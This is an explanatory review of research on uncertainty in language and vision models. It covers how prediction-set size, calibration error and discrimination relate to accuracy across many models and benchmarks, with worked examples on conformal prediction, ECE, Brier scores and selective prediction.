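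In all five series that came in several sizes, the largest model also had smaller sets on average than the smallest. For Llama-2, the average fell from 3.09 options at 7 billion parameters to 2.56 at 13 billion and 2.16 at 70 billion. There were exceptions on single tasks. On reading comprehension, for example, Qwen-72B was more accurate than Qwen-14B but had larger sets, with an average of 1.90 options compared with 1.74.

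Instruction tuning, further training that teaches a model to follow requests, provides clearer evidence that higher accuracy doesn't always come with smaller sets. When Ye and colleagues gave the tuned Llama-2 models the same prompts as the original ones, accuracy rose for the two smaller models and fell for the largest, but the sets grew for all three. Tuned Falcon models also became more accurate and had larger sets. These results are averages over LAC and APS, so the choice of score may explain part of the increase in set size.

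### What a larger set can mean

A larger set can mean that a model has less information about the answer, as with Falcon-7B, whose accuracy was close to chance. It can also mean that the model's probabilities have come to match its accuracy more closely. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) compared image classifiers before and after correcting their confidence with temperature scaling. For one classifier on photographs with 100 possible labels, the correction raised the average APS set from 5.31 labels to 9.14 but had almost no effect on LAC sets. The classifier looked much less certain by APS, even though its accuracy was the same and its confidence was better calibrated.

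*Does confidence calibration improve conformal prediction?* (2024) lowered the temperature instead, which makes a classifier more confident. One classifier's average APS set shrank from 20 labels to 5. Another classifier's sets grew again when its confidence became extreme. A buyer comparing these classifiers by APS set size could prefer one only because its probabilities were more exaggerated.

A confidently wrong model can look very certain until the threshold corrects for its errors. Suppose a model always gives its top option a probability of 0.97 but is right only 60% of the time. If we trusted its probabilities and kept adding options until they totalled 90%, every set would have one option and 40% of the sets would miss the right answer. LAC instead sets its threshold using questions with known answers. The right answer has a probability of 0.03 or less on 40% of those questions, so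 LAC must include some options with probabilities that low to reach 90% coverage, which makes many sets larger.

Uncertainty measures that use only the model's own probabilities make no such correction. Entropy, for example, is zero when a model puts all its probability on one option and highest when it spreads the probability evenly. *The Art of Saying "Maybe"* (Azad, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) measured both entropy and set size for models that answer questions about images. Gemma 3 4B was right 41.9% of the time with an average entropy of 0.18, while InternVL3 8B was right 56.8% of the time with an average entropy of 0.61. Gemma, the less accurate model, was much more certain by entropy but less certain by LAC, with sets of 4.4 options against 3.2 for InternVL3.

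Set size is therefore a better measure of how much a model's probabilities help narrow down the answer than of how sure the model appears. Zhang and Bates (2026) support this reading in *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* by proving that the reduction in set size from extra information lies between two generalized measures of information, apart from errors due to the model and the limited number of held-out questions.

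Comparisons also require similar coverage, because a model can have small sets simply by missing the right answer more often. According to *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026), smaller sets imply a tighter limit on the remaining uncertainty only when coverage is similar. It was not similar in Ye and colleagues' test on free-text trivia questions. Llama-2-13B had smaller sets than the more accurate Qwen-72B (2.40 answers against 2.63), but its sets contained a correct answer less often (84% of the time against 89%).

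Chau and Zargarbashi (2026) argue in *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* that set size is a coarse measure of uncertainty, even when coverage is equal. Suppose a set includes every option with a probability of at least 0.15. Probabilities of 0.80, 0.16, 0.02 and 0.02 give a set of two, and so do 0.49, 0.47, 0.02 and 0.02, even though the top two options are almost equally likely in the second case. In their experiments, combining results from several error rates often recovered useful information about which cases were more uncertain.

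### Results on newer models

Azad and colleagues repeated this kind of test on 18 models and six sets of image questions, including science diagrams and medical images. They conclude that models that know more "also know better what they don't know". The published averages for the 16 models with token probabilities support a narrower claim. Accuracy has a correlation of about −0.96 with set size under LAC, where −1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Its correlation is about −0.75 with set size under APS and about −0.60 with entropy. Set size under LAC corrects for errors most directly of the three measures, so some of its stronger correlation reflects accuracy itself rather than the models' ability to identify what they don't know.

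APS again reversed some comparisons. On science diagrams, Qwen 2.5 VL 72B was right 73.7% of the time and the 3B version 65.9%. The larger model's prediction sets were smaller than the 3B version's under LAC (1.8 options against 2.0) but larger under APS (4.2 against 3.4).

*URAG* (Nguyen, Dang et al., 2026) compared eight methods of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents before answering. More accurate methods tended to produce smaller sets (correlation −0.76). The main exception was REPLUG, which processes each document separately and then combines the probabilities. On coding questions, REPLUG and a basic retrieval method were both right 86% of the time, but REPLUG's sets averaged 3.50 options and the basic method's 1.69. REPLUG's sets also contained the right answer more often, 97% of the time against 92%, so they were larger than the target required. *URAG*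 attributes the difference to the way REPLUG combines probabilities, which makes it less dependent on any single document.

With ten irrelevant documents added to the ten that each method had retrieved, most methods became less accurate and less certain on two of the three tasks. Accuracy and certainty changed little on the third task, the coding questions that the language model already answered well without retrieval.

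The result is less clear for free-text answers, because researchers have to build the sets from a limited sample of generated answers. In *TECP* (2025), models generated ten answers to each question. With an allowed error rate of 10%, the sets kept almost nine of the ten and were nearly the same size for stronger and weaker models.

The newest models in these studies date from 2025, and most are small open ones, because many commercial services don't reveal token probabilities. To work around this, Azad and colleagues asked some models to state a likelihood for each option. The set sizes they report for Claude Haiku 4.5 are hard to trust, because they are identical on all six collections of questions, from medical images to mathematics.

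### When stated confidence departs from the model's probabilities

Chatbot users usually see only what the model writes about its confidence, not prediction sets or probabilities. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this stated confidence agrees with other signals in 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The models answered questions and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. On eight multiple-choice tasks, the researchers compared the rating with the token probability of the chosen option.

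The average correlation from question to question was only 0.135. Averaging the confidence for each combination of task, model and prompt before comparing raised it to 0.48. The increase is largely due to the pooling problem described earlier. Instruction-tuned models tended to have higher values on both signals, which created a trend across the two groups. The correlation was 0.26 within the group of original models and almost exactly zero within the tuned group.

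The researchers compared stated confidence with how much the meaning of five sampled answers varied on two free-text tasks. For tuned models, stated confidence was somewhat informative about this sampling-based uncertainty on trivia questions (correlations of 0.15 to 0.59), but barely so on questions about a passage in a conversation (−0.02 to 0.25).

The link is weak partly because many models give nearly the same rating every time, often between 8 and 10. Zhang and colleagues found that a wider spread of ratings went with a higher correlation, but also with larger gaps between the ratings and the token probabilities. Greater accuracy didn't reliably strengthen the link. The correlation tended to be higher on easier tasks, but across all eight tasks the trend was too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. The correlation rose with model size among the original models and stayed flat or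 fell among the tuned ones.

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than average token probability on the same questions. In the worst cases, stated confidence was high even though accuracy was low and token probabilities were widely spread. A weak model's stated confidence can therefore be as high as a strong model's, even when its token probabilities indicate uncertainty.

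Neither stated confidence nor token probability is a true measure of uncertainty, but stated confidence changed for reasons unrelated to the question. Zhang and colleagues tested three models by putting short remarks before the task. Praise raised the average confidence rating from 8.43 to 8.81 and lowered its correlation with token probability from 0.27 to 0.13. Criticism and irrelevant remarks, including one about discussing philosophy with a toaster, also raised the rating and weakened the correlation. Asking the models to base their ratings on their internal probabilities made no significant difference.

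## Are more accurate models better calibrated?

More accurate models are usually better calibrated when calibration is measured by expected calibration error (ECE) and confidence is the number a model states. But much of this link exists because many models state about 90% confidence whatever the question. A model that is right more often then has a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy, even if it is no better at judging its own answers. Equally accurate models can differ in ECE by a factor of two, and with other confidence signals, more accurate models can be worse calibrated.

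A more accurate image classifier can be worse calibrated. In 2017, Guo and colleagues compared a small network designed in 1998 with a 110-layer network from 2016 on photographs with 100 possible labels. The newer network mislabeled 31% of the photographs, and the older one mislabeled 45%. But the newer network's average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the older network's confidence and accuracy nearly matched. Training can keep raising a large network's confidence after its accuracy has stopped improving.

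Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the most recent classifiers were among the most accurate and the best calibrated. This was especially true of designs without convolutions, the local image filters that earlier networks relied on. Model size and the amount of training didn't fully explain the improvement, which suggested the design itself mattered.

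### Eighty language models on one test

Tao and colleagues tested 80 language models on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 multiple-choice questions on subjects from physics to law. They took three confidence scores from each response: the percentage stated in it, a second model's estimate based on the response's hedged wording, and the length-adjusted probability of its tokens.

More accurate models had much lower ECE. The correlation between accuracy and ECE in the published results is stronger than −0.95 when models state their confidence as a percentage. Gemma 3 1B was right on 17.5% of the questions and had an ECE of 0.78, while DeepSeek's reasoning model was right on 84.6% and had an ECE of 0.06. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones in the same series.

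Even so, Tao and colleagues conclude that high accuracy doesn't guarantee reliable confidence, and they cite GPT-4.1 as an accurate but poorly calibrated model. Comparing GPT-4.1 with three similarly accurate models partly supports their conclusion.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE, stated percentage | ECE, hedged wording | ECE, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79.1% | 0.176 | 0.166 | 0.074 |
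| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.7% | 0.131 | 0.122 | 0.158 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.5% | 0.177 | 0.162 | 0.091 |
| Grok 3 | 77.4% | 0.081 | 0.097 | 0.164 |

GPT-4.1's stated percentages were about twice as far off as Grok 3's. With token probabilities, however, GPT-4.1 had the lowest ECE of the four models and Grok 3 the highest. The paper's text also describes GPT-4.1 as poorly calibrated on token probabilities, but its full results contradict this.

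The paper's other main example is Qwen3-235B in reasoning mode, which works through a problem at length before answering. The text gives it an accuracy of only 67%, despite excellent confidence scores. The full results list it at 88.0%, one of the highest accuracies, with an ECE of 0.025 for stated percentages. If the second figure is right, this model follows the trend. The published accuracies also exclude responses that broke the answer format or ran out of space, an average of 17% of responses. They can therefore overstate the accuracy of a model that often fails to finish.

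### A private test of 15 commercial models

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker link between accuracy and calibration among the 15 commercial models it tested. The benchmark has 200 multiple-choice questions, kept private so that developers cannot train on them. They cover spatial reasoning, precise calculation, the exact wording of well-known texts, and facts a model has no way of knowing, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each model answered every question three times and gave a probability for each answer. One human volunteer also took the test, with internet access and a minute per question.

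| Respondent | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.141 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. Its Brier score tied with Claude Opus 4.6's to three decimal places, but several models had a lower ECE, and the human volunteer had the lowest. The tie is misleading because a more accurate model starts with an advantage on the Brier score. If Gemini had given its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, it would have scored 0.143. Its actual confidence levels lowered that score by 0.040, while Claude's lowered its score by 0.079, from 0.182.

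More accurate models tended to be better calibrated. Across all 15 models, the correlation between accuracy and ECE was about −0.79, or −0.71 without the outlier Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Models with similar accuracy could still differ greatly in calibration. Claude Opus 4.5 was right about as often as GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting (74.5% and 74.9%), but its ECE was nearly twice as high (0.141 and 0.078).

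ffrench-Constant and colleagues also report that five of the models had worse Brier scores than a calibrated guesser, who picks one of the four options at random and states 25% confidence. This sounds worse than it is. The guesser scores 0.1875, which is the outcome variance at 25% accuracy. Outcome variance is higher for any accuracy between 25% and 75%, so a model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% would also lose to the guesser, with a score of 0.24. All five models had accuracies in that range. Measured against the score each would get by always stating its own accuracy, two did better, two were about level and only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse.

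### The newest models

*Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 198 portraits. The models classified each portrait as a real photograph or AI-generated and rated their confidence. The researchers measured overconfidence as average confidence minus balanced accuracy, which gives real and generated portraits equal weight.

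Most of the 14 models tested in June 2026 were overconfident. Llama 4 Maverick was the worst, with an average confidence of 87.5% and a balanced accuracy of 58.3%, a gap of 29 percentage points. The gaps of the five models tested about four weeks later ranged from −5.7 to +3.3 points. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest accuracy, 92.8%, and a gap of only 0.1 points. It was 34.5 points more accurate than Llama 4 Maverick and about 5 points more confident, so its smaller gap came from higher accuracy rather than lower confidence.

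However, the more accurate models didn't always have smaller gaps. Kimi K3 was 80.9% accurate and underconfident by 0.8 points, while Claude Fable 5 was 88.6% accurate and underconfident by 5.7 points. A gap near zero is weaker evidence of good calibration than an ECE near zero, because overconfidence on some questions can cancel out underconfidence on others. When Kim and colleagues conclude that models still lag behind humans in "calibration", they are referring to a tendency to favour one of the two answers.

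GPT-5.6 Sol looked much worse in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), an audit of six models answering questions from a folder of synthetic financial documents. The models answered 41 questions three times each, first with only the relevant documents and then with the whole folder. Five also took an easier quiz on reading charts.

| Test | Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Gap (points) |
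|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart quiz | GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.1% | 97.9% | +0.8 |
| | Claude Fable 5 | 97.1% | 89.3% | −7.8 |
| Relevant documents only | GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.9% | 98.5% | +15.6 |
| | Claude Fable 5 | 89.4% | 91.8% | +2.4 |
| Whole folder | GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.9% | 97.7% | +18.8 |
| | Claude Fable 5 | 80.5% | 88.2% | +7.7 |

The table includes only answers with a stated confidence. Four of Fable 5's whole-folder answers had none, and all four were wrong. Counting them lowers its accuracy to 77.9%, slightly below Sol's.

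With the whole folder, the two models were about equally accurate, but Fable 5 was better calibrated. Expected calibration error, calculated over the audit's four confidence bands, was about 0.19 for Sol and 0.10 for Fable 5. Fable 5 was close to calibrated when it stated at least 90% confidence, but only 65% of the answers it gave with 80–89% confidence were right.

These figures may overstate overconfidence somewhat, because the automatic grader rejected some correct answers in an unexpected form, such as a date in another format. Sánchez found 46 such cases across all six models and both conditions, about 3% of the answers. Small differences between models also mean little with only 41 questions.

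In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (October 2026) tested six models as judges of other models' responses. The judges had to say whether each of 9,852 items contained a particular kind of error, such as a false fact or a broken instruction. GPT-6 Sol had the highest balanced accuracy on three of the five kinds of error, but its ECE of 0.157 made it worse calibrated than four of the other models. Those four are "decision models", which return a label and a probability without writing any text, and their ECEs ranged from 0.083 to 0.136. GPT-6 Luna had the highest ECE, at 0.187.

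This comparison doesn't clearly show higher accuracy with worse calibration, because balanced accuracy and ECE count errors differently. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to responses with and without errors, while ECE uses the ordinary share of right answers. On claims that conflict with a source document, GPT-6 Sol and the decision model from Perplexity tied at a balanced accuracy of about 82.7%. Their published error rates imply ordinary accuracies of about 79% for GPT-6 Sol and 87% for Perplexity's model, because GPT-6 Sol raised many more false alarms and most of the responses contained no such claim. The two models' confidence scores were also different kinds of signal, since GPT-6 Sol stated its own probabilities.

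Calibration also varies widely when systems choose an AI agent's next action from a fixed list. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested 18 systems on this task and found calibration errors from 2.6% to 26.6%. GPT-6.1 Sol was the most accurate, at 88.4%.

### How higher accuracy lowers ECE by itself

Suppose a model gives every answer the same confidence $q$ and gets a share $a$ of the answers right. All its answers fall in one bin, so

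$$\text{ECE} = |q-a|, \qquad \text{BS} = a(1-q)^2 + (1-a)q^2 = q^2 + a(1-2q).$$

If a model with accuracy $a$ gives every answer the same confidence $q$, it is overconfident when $a$ is below $q$, and its ECE is then $q-a$. With a confidence of 0.9, raising accuracy from 60% to 80% cuts ECE from 0.30 to 0.10 and the Brier score from 0.33 to 0.17. The model still gives right and wrong answers the same confidence, so that confidence still doesn't help identify errors.

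Yang and colleagues show that the same thing can happen when confidence varies. Let a model's average confidence be $\mu_1$ on right answers and $\mu_0$ on wrong ones. If it is overconfident in every bin, ECE is simply its average confidence minus its accuracy, which works out to

$$\text{ECE} = (1-a)\,\mu_0 - (1-\mu_1)\,a.$$

Suppose two models both have an average confidence of 0.95 on right answers and 0.85 on wrong ones. If one is 60% accurate and the other 80%, their ECEs are 0.31 and 0.13, a difference due entirely to accuracy.

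The Qwen3 series in the 80-model test comes close to this. The table shows ECE for stated percentages, with reasoning mode off.

| Parameters | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.248 | 0.663 | 0.911 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.399 | 0.499 | 0.898 |
| 4 billion | 0.529 | 0.370 | 0.899 |
| 8 billion | 0.587 | 0.320 | 0.907 |
| 14 billion | 0.632 | 0.266 | 0.898 |
| 32 billion | 0.697 | 0.228 | 0.925 |

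For a model that is overconfident in every bin, the last column equals its average stated confidence. The column barely changes, while accuracy nearly triples. If this holds for these models, the larger ones were better calibrated almost entirely because they were right more often, rather than because they stated more suitable confidence.

Reasoning mode gives a similar result. Accuracy rose with it at every size of Qwen3, although Tao and colleagues argue that reasoning mode improves confidence scores without needing higher accuracy. For the 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 58.7% to 84.0% while ECE fell from 0.320 to 0.073, so their sum barely changed, from 0.907 to 0.913.

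The results differed when confidence was measured by agreement between repeated answers. Because ECE is at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy, the published ECE and accuracy figures put limits on average confidence. Average agreement was at most 0.58 for the smallest Qwen3 model and at least 0.61 for the 32-billion-parameter model. The smallest model therefore had lower confidence by this measure, although it was still overconfident.

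A lower ECE helps users even if it comes only from higher accuracy, because someone who takes "90%" at face value will be misled less often. But the benefit may not carry over to harder questions. GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence in all three of the audit's tests, which looked almost perfectly calibrated on the chart quiz but was 19 points too high on the whole folder.

### Comparing models at equal accuracy

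To separate the two effects, Yang and colleagues propose three comparisons, together called ACE, that control for accuracy. For example, a small model might answer ten questions, get five right and output a confidence of 0.80 each time. A large model might get the same five right plus three more and output 0.95 each time. The ordinary ECEs would be 0.30 for the small model and 0.15 for the large one.

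The instance-aligned comparison keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. Here that leaves seven questions. Both models got five of them right, so each has an accuracy of 71%. The small model's ECE falls to 0.09, while the large model's rises to 0.24.

The distribution-aligned comparison keeps all the answers but reweights them so that the large model's accuracy matches the small model's. Each of the large model's eight right answers gets a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and each of its two wrong answers gets 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. Its accuracy becomes 50%, and its ECE rises to 0.45.

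In the candidate-aligned comparison, both models rate the same pool of answers, including each other's. Suppose each model keeps its usual confidence in its own answers and gives 0.20 to any different answer from the other. Suppose also that they gave different wrong answers to the two questions both missed. The pool then has 15 answers, eight of them right, and the ECE is 0.33 for the small model and 0.17 for the large one.

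Qwen2.5 shows the same pattern on the trivia questions in TriviaQA. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 41.4% correctly, and the 72-billion-parameter model answered 71.7% correctly.

| Comparison | Small model (example) | Large model (example) | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ECE | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.328 | 0.206 |
| Instance-aligned | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.270 | 0.276 |
| Distribution-aligned | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.328 | 0.400 |
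| Candidate-aligned | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.284 | 0.186 |

The larger Qwen model has the lower ordinary ECE. The smaller model does better on the distribution-aligned comparison, the two are almost tied on the instance-aligned one, and the larger model still does better on the candidate-aligned one.

Yang and colleagues ran these comparisons on eight pairs of models and five sets of questions. Three pairs were a small and a large model from the same series. The other five were the same model with thinking on and off, or at high and low reasoning effort. They measured confidence by the model's stated confidence, the agreement among ten answers, and the probability the model gave to "true" when asked whether its answer was right.

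Controlling for accuracy reversed which model ranked higher in 265 of 720 comparisons (37%). The rate varied with the measure and the type of comparison, reaching at most 53% for small against large models and 65% for thinking against non-thinking models. Reversals were more common when the models' accuracies differed by more than ten percentage points.

Many individual reversals could be due to chance. For expected calibration error (ECE), at least one of the three comparisons reversed the ranking in 86 of 120 combinations of model pair, question set and confidence method. Only 31 of these remained after the researchers required clear evidence for both the original ranking and the reversed one.

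Some calibration advantages held up under controls. On TriviaQA with high reasoning effort, GPT-OSS 120B had a lower expected calibration error for stated confidence than GPT-OSS 20B (0.118 against 0.250), and all three controlled comparisons also favored the larger model. All the models had downloadable weights, so it is unclear how often rankings would reverse among the leading commercial models.

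The study also reports a correlation of −0.67 between differences in accuracy and differences in ordinary ECE across 40 combinations of model pair and question set. If all the models had been overconfident and stated the same constant confidence, the correlation would have been exactly −1. It was weaker because the models' confidence also differed, sometimes in ways that worsened calibration. On FreshQA, a set of factual questions, thinking raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 31.3% to 41.6% but also raised the ECE of its stated confidence from 0.376 to 0.528.

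### What a reversal can mean

A reversal doesn't prove that the more accurate model was badly calibrated. In a variation of the ten-question example, the large model's confidence is always 0.80, which matches its accuracy, and the small model's is always 0.70, although it is right half the time. The large model is perfectly calibrated and the small one is overconfident by 0.20. The distribution-aligned comparison then lowers the large model's accuracy to 50%. The large model now appears overconfident by 0.30, and so worse calibrated than the small one, only because its confidence matched its original, higher accuracy.

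The instance-aligned comparison has a similar problem, because it removes the questions that only the stronger model got right. A model that was well calibrated on the full set may look overconfident on the remaining questions. Yang and colleagues describe their comparisons as diagnostic tools and recommend reporting them alongside the ordinary scores.

The ordinary and controlled scores therefore have different uses. A hospital choosing between two systems needs to know how far it can trust each system's stated confidence on the hospital's cases. Ordinary ECE on those cases measures this, including any effect of higher accuracy. A researcher studying whether larger models are better at judging their own answers needs to account for accuracy. Reweighting is one way to do that, but measuring how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones is more direct.

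### Why the correlation can change sign

If a model's confidence stays the same, its expected calibration error (ECE) falls as accuracy rises only while the model is overconfident. If its confidence $q$ is below its accuracy $a$, ECE is $a-q$, which grows as accuracy rises. Whether a study finds a negative or a positive correlation between accuracy and ECE therefore depends partly on whether the models' confidence scores tend to be too high or too low.

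*Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) explains that long reasoning can push probabilities up or down. Once a model has written out its reasoning, the final answer often follows almost automatically, so its tokens get very high probabilities even if the reasoning was wrong. But the probability of the whole response can be very low just because the response is long. For example, 200 tokens with a probability of 0.99 each give a total probability of about 0.13.

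Suppose one model is right 50% of the time and another 90%, and both assign a probability of 0.99 to every final answer and 0.13 to every whole response. If confidence is the final answer's probability, their expected calibration errors (ECEs) are 0.49 and 0.09, so the more accurate model looks better calibrated. If confidence is the whole response's probability, their ECEs are 0.37 and 0.77, so the more accurate model looks worse calibrated.

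Li and colleagues' method falls between these extremes. It traces back from the answer through the model's attention weights, which indicate how much each earlier token contributed to the next one. It keeps at most ten important tokens, then estimates the answer's probability by adding up the probabilities of their most likely variations. The resulting confidence could be above or below accuracy, depending on the model and the task.

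In the 80-model test, Phi-4-reasoning was underconfident when its confidence was measured by token probabilities. It was right 91.5% of the time, but its ECE was 0.219. Overconfidence can account for at most 0.085 of this, because only 8.5% of its answers were wrong, so the rest must come from confidence that was too low. When the model stated its confidence as a percentage, its ECE was 0.075.

Whether the correlation between accuracy and calibration is positive or negative can also depend on what a study varies. Tao and colleagues compare different models on the same questions, while Yang and colleagues compare differences within pairs of models over several question sets. When a study pools several tasks, differences in their difficulty can affect the result more than the choice of model does. Liu and colleagues tested a group of decision models that included GPT-6 Luna and found that the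 dataset explained 58% of the variation in overconfidence, while the model explained only 15%.

Even for a single model, higher accuracy can go with either better or worse calibration. In the audit of financial questions, Claude Fable 5 was right 97.1% of the time on the chart quiz and underconfident by 7.8 points. When given only the relevant documents, it was less accurate but better calibrated, with a gap of 2.4 points. When given the whole folder, it was less accurate still and overconfident by 7.7 points. Higher accuracy therefore went with worse calibration across the two easier tests, but with better calibration across the two harder ones.

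## Does confidence pick out the errors?

Discrimination measures how well an AI system's confidence separates its errors from its correct answers. When discrimination is poor, people who check only the low-confidence answers will miss many of the errors. Most current models discriminate better than chance, and the stated confidence of more accurate models tends to discriminate better. But a well-calibrated model can still discriminate poorly, and every confidence signal misses some errors.

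### Accepting some answers and checking the rest

Selective prediction means accepting a system's most confident answers and leaving the rest to a person. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow (1970), who derived the best rule for balancing errors against rejected cases.

To plot an accuracy–coverage curve, the user sorts the answers from highest to lowest confidence, accepts every answer at or above a threshold, and measures the accuracy of the accepted answers. The user then lowers the threshold in steps and plots this accuracy against coverage, the share of answers accepted. The curve starts high and falls to the system's overall accuracy at 100% coverage if confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones well, and is roughly flat if confidence is useless.

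Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), where risk is the error rate among accepted answers. As *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) explains, one can accept the most confident answer, then the top two, then the top three, and so on. If $R_{(i)}$ is the error rate among the top $i$ of $N$ answers, then

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_{(i)}.$$

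Suppose one of four answers is wrong, and we measure the error rate on the most confident answer, then on the top two, the top three and all four. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average of these four rates, and lower is better. If the wrong answer has the lowest confidence, the rates are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, and AURC is 0.06. If it has the highest confidence, they are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and AURC is 0.52.

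*Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) measured such curves in September 2026 for Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that chooses from a fixed list of options and returns a probability for each without writing any text. In one test, MetaMedQA, Jev got 346 of the 1,373 six-option medical examination questions wrong.

| Threshold | Share of answers accepted | Accuracy of accepted answers | Share of all errors left for a person to check |
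|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 74.8% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 88.1% | 81.3% | about 35% |
| 0.8 | 63.1% | 91.3% | about 78% |
| 0.9 | 52.9% | 93.4% | 86% |

If a doctor checked every answer with a stated probability below 0.9, they would check 47% of the answers and see 86% of the errors. Checking the same number at random would turn up only about 47% of the errors. With the threshold, 48 errors would still go unchecked.

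### Better calibration without better selection

The study compared Jev with GPT-6 Sol, which wrote a probability for each option along with its answer. The table shows GPT-6 Sol's results at its default reasoning setting. PubMedQA has 500 research questions, each to be answered from an abstract, and DiagnosisArena-MCQ has 915 difficult published cases with four possible diagnoses each.

| Test | Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Share of answers at 0.9 or above | Accuracy of those answers |
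|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMedQA | Jev | 74.8% | 0.063 | 0.845 | 52.9% | 93.4% |
| | GPT-6 Sol | 82.7% | 0.146 | 0.801 | 93.2% | 85.9% |
| PubMedQA | Jev | 78.4% | 0.141 | 0.766 | 76.8% | 87.8% |
| | GPT-6 Sol | 78.2% | 0.141 | 0.732 | 74.2% | 86.0% |
| DiagnosisArena-MCQ | Jev | 59.8% | 0.105 | 0.645 | 17.3% | 75.9% |
| | GPT-6 Sol | 82.4% | 0.084 | 0.768 | 71.1% | 91.1% |

On MetaMedQA, Jev had better calibration and discrimination than GPT-6 Sol, which gave a probability of at least 0.9 to 180 of its 237 errors. The two models accept very different shares of the questions at a threshold of 0.9, where Jev looks much safer. When Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho raised GPT-6 Sol's threshold until it accepted 52.8% of the questions, its accuracy on them was 94.2%. Jev reached 93.9% while accepting slightly fewer, 49.7%. Over the whole risk-coverage curve, GPT-6 Sol had the better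 AURC, 0.070 against 0.087.

GPT-6 Sol could match Jev because it made fewer errors overall. The error rate at a given coverage depends on a model's accuracy and on how well its confidence ranks its answers, but not on whether the confidence numbers are right. Calibration matters when someone chooses the threshold. A hospital that trusted GPT-6 Sol's "90%" would accept far more errors than it expected, so it would have to choose the threshold using its own cases with known answers.

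No threshold made Jev reliable on the difficult diagnoses. Its ECE was close to GPT-6 Sol's, and the difference could be due to chance, but its AUROC was only 0.645. Raising its threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 halved the share of accepted cases, from 34.3% to 17.3%, but raised accuracy only from 74.5% to 75.9%, so about one in four of its most confident diagnoses was still wrong.

The study also included 34 diagnostic cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, too few to measure calibration or selective prediction reliably. Jev was right on 61.8% of them and GPT-6 Sol on 82.4%. Across all four tests, including runs of GPT-6 Sol without reasoning, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 5.8 to 16.0 percentage points.

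Both models rarely recognized questions that had no answer. For 162 MetaMedQA questions, the correct option was "I don't know or cannot answer", and 100 of these were about an organ that doesn't exist. Jev chose this option for 10.5% of the 162 and GPT-6 Sol for 8.6%. The instructions didn't mention that some questions might be unanswerable. The study also didn't test whether low probabilities would have flagged these questions, so a probability threshold might still have sent some of them to a doctor.

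Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho ran each test once, with one prompt, on questions that may have been in the models' training data. The confidence scores also came from different sources, since Jev returns probabilities directly and GPT-6 Sol writes them in its response. This didn't necessarily put GPT-6 Sol at a disadvantage, because without reasoning, its written probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than its token probabilities did on PubMedQA (AUROC 0.786 against 0.560).

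### How closely calibration and discrimination are linked

Li and colleagues found an average correlation of only −0.15 between ECE and AUROC among nine open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They measured confidence with their attention-based method on three sets of reasoning questions. If better-calibrated models also discriminated better, the correlation would be strongly negative, because lower ECE means better calibration and higher AUROC means better discrimination.

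Before calculating either measure, Li and colleagues removed answers at random until half of the remaining ones were right, so differences in accuracy between models could not have produced the link. But nine models are too few for a precise estimate, and the true correlation could be moderate in either direction. When they varied their method's settings instead of the model, the correlation was 0.49, so settings with better discrimination tended to have worse calibration.

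Tao and colleagues also conclude from their 80-model test that calibration (measured by ECE) and discrimination (measured by AUROC) are largely separate, especially when confidence is judged from hedged wording. By that measure of confidence, GPT-4.1 nano had a much worse ECE than Phi-4-reasoning (0.252 versus 0.064) but a better AUROC (0.781 versus 0.601).

For stated percentages, by contrast, their published results show a correlation of about −0.9 between ECE and AUROC across the models, so the better-calibrated models usually discriminated better. Accuracy explains much of this. The weakest models were highly overconfident and had AUROCs close to 0.5, while the strongest did well on both measures. Among models that were right at least 75% of the time, the correlation is only about −0.1, or −0.5 without the outlier Phi-4-reasoning.

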